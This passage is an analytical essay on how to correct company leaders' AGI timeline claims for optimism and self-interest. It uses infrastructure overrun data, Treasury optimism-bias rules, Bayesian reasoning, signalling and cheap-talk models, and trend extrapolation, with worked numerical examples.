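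The spread of past cost overruns matters as much as the average. Rail projects overran by 45 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points, according to Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*. Bridges and tunnels overran by 34 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 62.4 points. A planner who adds only the average will still run out of money on about half of all projects. If overruns followed a bell curve, an 80 percent chance of staying within budget would require adding about 77 percent for a railway and 86 percent for a bridge or tunnel, although bridges and tunnels overrun by less on average. Real overruns don't follow the curve closely, so these figures are rough.

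Flyvbjerg found that the margin of underestimation varies widely from project to project, as the large standard deviations show. He used this to reject the argument, sometimes made by planners, that projects are still ranked correctly because everyone underestimates by the same margin. Using one ratio for every AI leader has the same problem. In early 2025 Hassabis was saying five to ten years while Elon Musk was saying that year or the next, and they can hardly both have needed the same correction.

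HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging public spending, requires officials to make this kind of correction by lengthening timetables and raising cost estimates at the outset. They must base the changes on their own organization's past errors if it has measured them. Otherwise, they can use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, which come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of large British public projects.

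The guidance gives a range for each type of project. For a standard building, the upper figures are 4 percent on time and 24 percent on cost. For equipment and development projects, which include software and "leading edge" work, they are 54 percent and 200 percent. These upper figures are the average overruns that Mott MacDonald found at an early planning stage, not worst cases, and officials are supposed to start there and come down as they deal with the causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, planners expect a specialist hospital to take 28 months, and adding 39 percent makes that about 39 months. If they hire experienced contractors, reuse a proven design and investigate the site, the addition falls to 30 percent and the total to about 36 months.

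Mott MacDonald also broke the delays down by cause, which helps in judging the defense that the money never came. For unusual buildings such as specialist hospitals, it attributed 22 percent of the delay to a poor business case and 3 percent to the availability of funding. These figures suggest that public projects don't usually run late for lack of funds, but they don't settle whether fusion did, because fusion was short of money for far longer than most hospitals are.

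The seven earlier promises with the clearest schedule ratios can also serve as a reference class. The ratios are just under 1 for Apollo, which finished slightly early; 1.4 for the Shuttle; 1.8 for rough machine translation; 1.9 for the Space Launch System; 3 for laser ignition; about 4 for the halving of cancer deaths, if the present trend continues; and 7 or more for the artificial heart. The median is 1.9.

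| Source of the ratio | Ratio | "Two to three years" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury range for equipment and development projects | 1.1 to 1.54 | 2.2 to 4.6 years |
| Median of the seven promises | 1.9 | 3.8 to 5.7 years |
| AI leaders' short forecasts | 1 to 3 | 2 to 9 years |
| Artificial heart | At least 7 | At least 14 to 21 years |

The Treasury's percentages are probably too small for AGI. They apply once a project has an outline business case, when officials know what they are buying and roughly how someone will make it, and HM Treasury warns that earlier estimates may need larger additions. The ratios for the seven promises are probably too large, because most of those promises are famous for having been broken. The Green Book's advice to start from an organization's own errors is sound but hard to follow here, because there are only two results to use: Dario Amodei's forecast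 about code, which had a ratio of 3, and OpenAI's "research intern", which arrived on time.

### Would the leader have said it anyway?

Moving a forecast date later assumes that the forecast will eventually come true, which it may not. To judge whether a claim is true, a reader can use its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that someone would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false.

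Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI will arrive within three years, and a company leader then announces that it will. The forecaster judges that the leader would be 90 percent likely to say so if it were true, and still 60 percent likely if it were false, because leaders tend to be optimists and gain from an early date. In 100 such situations, the claim would be true in 20, and the leader would make it in 18 of those. It would be false in 80, and the leader would make it in 48 of those. The leader would therefore be right in 18 of 66 announcements, so the announcement raises the forecaster's estimate from 20 percent to 27 percent.

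The result depends heavily on how often the leader would make the claim if it were false:

| Chance of making the claim if it is false | Estimate after the claim | Estimate if the leader does not make it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 20% |

*The forecaster starts at 20 percent, and the leader makes the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true.*

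The last row shows a common mistake among critics of AI companies, which is to treat "they would say that anyway" as a reason to believe the opposite. If a leader would make the claim whether or not it was true, the claim is not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 20 percent.

A leader's claim is evidence that it is false only if the leader is more likely to make it when it is false. This can happen because a company with a nearly finished product may prefer to keep quiet and surprise its rivals, while one with nothing to show may need a date to keep its investors interested. If the first company would make the claim half the time and the second 80 percent of the time, hearing it should lower the estimated chance that it is true from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

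The right-hand column shows that an interested party's silence can be stronger evidence than its claim. When the chance of a false claim is 0.6, hearing the claim raises the probability by seven points, and not hearing it lowers the probability by 14. When Helion removed its prediction of electricity by 2028 from its website, the removal was better evidence about its schedule than the original promise. This applies only when the leader chooses to be silent. The lack of dates in a share filing mostly reflects legal caution.

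Nobody has counted how often AI leaders make such claims when they are false, so the 0.6 is a guess. A leader's own history can improve that guess. Hassabis evidently could resist naming the nearest date in 2025, when he already had a company to promote, so his shorter forecast in 2026 is stronger evidence than the same forecast from someone who has always said two years. It would be stronger still if Google had not begun raising money for AI in between.

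### Five leaders are not five witnesses

Several AI leaders have named dates within a few years of one another, but each additional date is not necessarily further confirmation. In the example, a leader is 1.5 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. If five such claims were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 7.6, which would raise the forecaster's probability from 20 percent to about 65 percent.

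But the leaders aren't independent, because the same investment boom affects them all. Suppose that if AGI is not near, there is a 60 percent chance of a boom anyway. In a boom, each leader has a 90 percent chance of making the claim, and otherwise a 15 percent chance. If AGI is not near, each leader still makes the claim 60 percent of the time, but the leaders now tend to make it together. All five do so about 35 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent if AGI is near. Hearing the claim from all five raises the forecaster's estimate that AGI is near to only 29 percent, hardly more than hearing it from one.

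The same reasoning applies to shared evidence. Five leaders who have read the same benchmark results, and whose staff move between their companies, are largely relying on the same evidence. Shane Legg is a partial exception, because in 2009, before the boom and before he had a company, he published a date close to his present one.

### Correcting for a bias of uncertain size

A forecaster who already has an estimate can combine it with a company leader's date. Suppose the forecaster expects AGI in 15 years, with a standard deviation of 8 years, or about a two-thirds chance that it will take between 7 and 23. The leader says three years. The forecaster believes that the honest error in the leader's private estimate has a standard deviation of 4 years, and that such leaders shorten their dates by about four years on average. The leader's private estimate is therefore probably about seven years.

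The next step is to decide how far to move from 15 towards 7. The forecaster squares each standard deviation to get a variance and calculates a weight:

weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + variance of the honest error + variance of the bias)

If the forecaster is fairly sure about the size of the exaggeration, with a standard deviation of 3 years, the weight is 64 ÷ (64 + 16 + 9), or 0.72, so the estimate moves 72 percent of the way and ends at 9.2 years. If the standard deviation is 10 years, the weight is 64 ÷ (64 + 16 + 100), or 0.36, and the estimate ends at 12.2 years.

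| What the forecaster believes about the exaggeration | Weight | New estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 0.80 | 5.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Exactly 4 years | 0.80 | 8.6 years | 3.6 years |
| About 4 years, give or take 3 | 0.72 | 9.2 years | 4.2 years |
| About 4 years, give or take 10 | 0.36 | 12.2 years | 6.4 years |

In the second row, the leader exaggerates by exactly four years every time. The forecaster can add four years back and lose no information, just as someone can tell the time from a clock that is always ten minutes fast. The forecaster loses information only when the size of the exaggeration is uncertain.

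The formula is only an approximation, because bell curves allow for negative waiting times and a leader who privately expects AGI in five years can't shorten the date by ten years. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. A forecaster who began at 8 years with a standard deviation of 5 would end at 7.5 after hearing the same leader, if the bias is again uncertain by 3 years.

### Why exaggeration continues when nobody believes it

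People can have a reason to exaggerate even when listeners correct for it, because listeners will discount an honest claim too. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models a similar problem with company profits. In the model, managers can raise this year's profits by sacrificing larger ones later, for example by neglecting customers in ways that no outsider can see. Investors know that managers do this and mark down reported profits by the right amount, so the share price is correct. But they mark down every report, so a manager who stopped inflating profits would make the company look worse than it is. Stein compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who would both gain by cooperating each have a reason not to.

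AI leaders may be in a similar position. If investors add four years to every leader's date, they will conclude that a leader who says AGI is ten years away expects it in 14. A leader who does expect it in ten years would have to say six for investors to arrive at ten.

According to Stein, the pressure rises when a company has to sell new shares to pay for its investments, as AI developers have done repeatedly. He also noted that investors in young companies give less weight to current profits, which are a poor guide to a product that does not exist yet. They still have to judge the company by something, so much of the pressure probably falls on the product's arrival date.

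Although nobody in the model is fooled by the inflation, it still does harm because the managers give up good investments. Overpromised dates can do similar damage. NASA, for example, strained its spare parts supply and crew training trying to reach a flight rate it had promised years before.

Stein assumed that investors know how much managers want a high share price. Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia dropped that assumption in a 2000 model, which Nguyen describes in *Reporting Bias* (2015). Each manager has a private reason to push the price up or down, and investors know only the average, so they can correct only for the typical manager's exaggeration. The formula above still gives the weight they should put on a report, with an added term for their uncertainty about the manager's motives. They should give a report less weight when motives are harder to read or when managers have less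 to lose by exaggerating. A date given in an interview should therefore get less weight than one in a document that can lead to a lawsuit.

The model also implies that being able to exaggerate can hurt a manager. If investors are fairly sure that the manager wants a high price, they correct for nearly all of the exaggeration, and the manager still bears any harm it causes them. The manager would then be better off if exaggeration were impossible. A company that is confident about its date therefore has a reason to limit its own ability to exaggerate, by accepting a penalty or publishing a precise definition in advance.

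Some evidence suggests that people's claims are more useful when their motives are known. In 2006 American regulators made companies disclose more about how they paid their executives. *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports* (Zheng and Zou, 2017) compared companies already covered by the new rules with companies not yet covered. Share prices responded more strongly to the covered companies' earnings reports, although disclosure had not removed the executives' incentives. Similarly, outsiders could more easily correct an AI leader's date if they knew how the leader's pay and shareholding depended on meeting it.

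With enough reports, researchers can measure the uncertainty that reporting adds. *Earnings Management and Earnings Quality* estimated that the variance of this noise averaged 45 percent of the variance of the real changes in companies' earnings. Companies report earnings every few months, so errors show up quickly. No leader's AGI date has come true yet, and few have passed, so the choice between 3 and 10 years in the example has to be a judgment.

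### Cheap talk

Even cheap talk can carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Because their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, not the exact figure.

Suppose AGI will arrive at some point in the next 20 years, and every date is equally likely. A leader knows the true date and wants a listener to believe it is a year earlier. If the listener took exact dates at face value, the leader would always take a year off, and the listener would soon learn to add it back. Exact dates therefore stop being informative, but the leader can still credibly say which of three ranges the date falls in: less than 10.7 years away, between 10.7 and 17.3 years away, or more than 17.3 years away.

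These ranges work because the leader has no reason to choose the wrong one. Suppose a leader knows that the wait is 10.7 years and wants the listener to believe 9.7. The first statement would lead the listener to guess 5.3 years, the middle of its range, and the second would lead to a guess of 14. Both guesses are equally far from 9.7, so this leader has no preference. A leader who knows that the wait is shorter prefers the first statement, and one who knows that it is longer prefers the second.

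The earliest range is the widest, so near dates lose the most precision. Precision falls quickly as the leader's and listener's interests diverge. If the leader wants the listener to be wrong by four years, the only credible statements are "within 18 years" and "later than that". At five years or more, the listener learns nothing from the leader's statements, even though the leader knows the exact date.

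Real leaders do somewhat better than the model predicts, because they speak many times and can damage their reputations, and because some people dislike lying. But the model can explain vague language without assuming trickery. Masayoshi Son's "very, very soon" and Safe Superintelligence's "within reach" may be about as precise as someone with a stake in the outcome can be and still be credible.

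### Penalties and other costly signals

A costly signal, such as agreeing to a penalty clause, separates people who believe a date from people who doubt it, but only if the cost is in the right range. The penalty must be high enough that people who doubt the date would refuse it, and low enough that people who believe the date would still accept it.

Suppose a fusion company would gain an extra $100 million of investment by promising to deliver in 2028 instead of a later year. If it believes it has an 80 percent chance of meeting that date, its expected cost from any penalty for missing it is 20 percent of the penalty, compared with 90 percent if it believes it has a 10 percent chance.

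| Penalty for missing the date | Expected cost to the confident company | Expected cost to the doubtful company | Who still names 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | $45 million | Both |
| $200 million | $40 million | $180 million | Only the confident one |
| $600 million | $120 million | $540 million | Neither |

A penalty distinguishes the two companies only if it is between about $111 million and $500 million. A smaller one doesn't make the promised date more credible. Helion and Microsoft have not published the size of the penalty in their contract, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. A penalty is also weaker if the start-up would be bankrupt and unable to pay by the time it missed the date, or if it could avoid paying by arguing over what counts as "initial operations".

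A costly signal shows that the speaker believes the date, not that the date is right. Splitting the earlier example by what the leaders believe shows how much this matters. Suppose 200 leaders could each claim that AGI will arrive within three years, and the claim would be true for 40 of them. Of those 40, 35 believe it. Of the other 160, 80 believe it too, because people who found AI companies tend to be optimists. All 115 believers make the claim, and so does one in five of the other 85. That produces 132 claims, of which 36, or 27 percent, are true.

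If a perfect costly signal stopped everyone who does not believe the claim from making it, 115 claims would remain, of which 35, or 30 percent, would be true. Removing every liar would raise the share of true claims by only three percentage points. The figures are invented and use the same 0.9 and 0.6 as before, but removing liars helps little wherever most of the false claims come from sincere people. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg sincerely believed his claim about the artificial heart, so such a signal would not have stopped him from making it.

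Large investments can mislead in the same way. According to Flyvbjerg, the Channel Tunnel went 80 percent over budget on construction and 140 percent over on financing, far more than its share prospectus had allowed for. The buyers of those shares risked their own money, but they had relied on the company's figures, so their investment was hardly independent evidence that the figures were right. Investors in AI companies often rely on the companies for information too. As with the ten honest bidders, those who invest most are likely to be those whose estimates were highest.

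It also matters whether the spending would be a mistake if the date were wrong. Anthropic's commitments of about $800 billion are strong evidence that its leaders expect demand for AI to grow enormously. They are weaker evidence for any particular year, because the same data centers could pay for themselves by running useful software even if AGI took until 2040. Executives are also mostly committing their investors' money. A leader's promise to give up a large personal stake if AGI had not arrived by a stated year would be much clearer evidence, but no leader with a prominent forecast has publicly made one.

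### Forecasters without a stake

Forecasts from people who gain nothing from an early date don't need to be discounted for self-interest, but they can still be wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collected forecasts from experts who mostly had no stake in the AI companies. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours and use 7 percent of the country's electricity. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what company leaders had warned of.

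The panel's median forecast also gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, or about 6 percent a year if spread evenly. OpenAI's agents solved one ten months after the panel published its report. Events with a 6 percent chance do sometimes happen, but the miss fits the general pattern of 2025 and 2026, when outsiders mostly expected too little of AI.

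The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their answers came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A forecaster who uses only the median ignores this variation and will be too confident.

Outsiders and company leaders have recently erred in opposite directions, at least on questions that anyone can check, so the true date probably lies between their two estimates. Using both estimates as rough limits is more informative than picking the group that seems more trustworthy, but it fails if both groups miss the same obstacle, as nearly everyone did with the artificial heart.

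### Extending a measured trend

Trends in test results have an advantage over both groups' forecasts because anyone can extend them without trusting a company. In April 2026 the best AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with an 80 percent success rate. If the length of these tasks doubles every four months, AI will be able to complete tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) by around March 2028 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) by the middle of 2029. If it doubles every eight months, AI will reach those lengths in early 2030 and the middle of 2032.

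The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on difficult choices about whether AGI corresponds to a task of a month or a year, and whether software is a fair stand-in for other work. Each choice moves the date by a year or more, and an interested party can make the choices that suit it. But the choices are visible, so a critic can change one and see how the date moves.

Trends also break. By the time Epoch AI asked people to forecast test results for 2025, a single OpenAI model, o3, had raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 percent to 24. Anyone who had extended the trend before o3 appeared would have guessed far too low. Most of the forecasters' median answers were close, which suggests that they used the trend but also adjusted for recent news.

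### Discounting twice

Applying several of these corrections to the same date can make a forecast worse, because each one already covers several causes of error. A schedule ratio measures how late things were for any reason, including exaggeration, honest optimism, selection and technical trouble. If a date has already been stretched by a ratio, adding more years because the speaker has a motive counts exaggeration twice.

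Suppose the forecaster who started at 15 years and arrived at 9.2 then doubles that figure to 18.5, because technology projects usually take twice as long as promised. A well-informed leader's claim that AGI is three years away has now moved the estimate later. That could make sense only if the leader was more likely to say "three years" when the true wait was long.

Under a Treasury rule, officials reduce the allowance for optimism when they pay to prevent a risk it covers. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), officials plan a difficult civil engineering project for £100 million and add 66 percent for optimism, for a total of £166 million. They then find a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The project now costs £110 million, and they cut the allowance from £66 million to £36 million because it had partly covered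 that risk. The new total is £146 million. If they had kept the full allowance, they would have budgeted £176 million and might have rejected a good project.

An AGI forecast may already include some discount for overpromising. If a leader says "two years" in an interview and "possibly by 2030" in a document that lawyers have checked, the second date needs a smaller correction. An estimate from a survey of researchers also reflects the companies' claims, discounted by however much the researchers doubted them. Someone who starts from the survey and then adjusts for the same claims counts them twice, which biases the estimate toward an early date.

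Probabilities need different treatment from dates. Legg gives a 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028, so he already allows a 35 percent chance that it will take longer. Doubling the waiting time would treat his forecast as a promise. It would be better to check how often things happen when he says they are 65 percent likely, but he has not published enough such forecasts. Until he does, a forecaster can ask how much more likely Legg would be to give so high a figure if minimal AGI were coming before 2028 than if it were ten years away.
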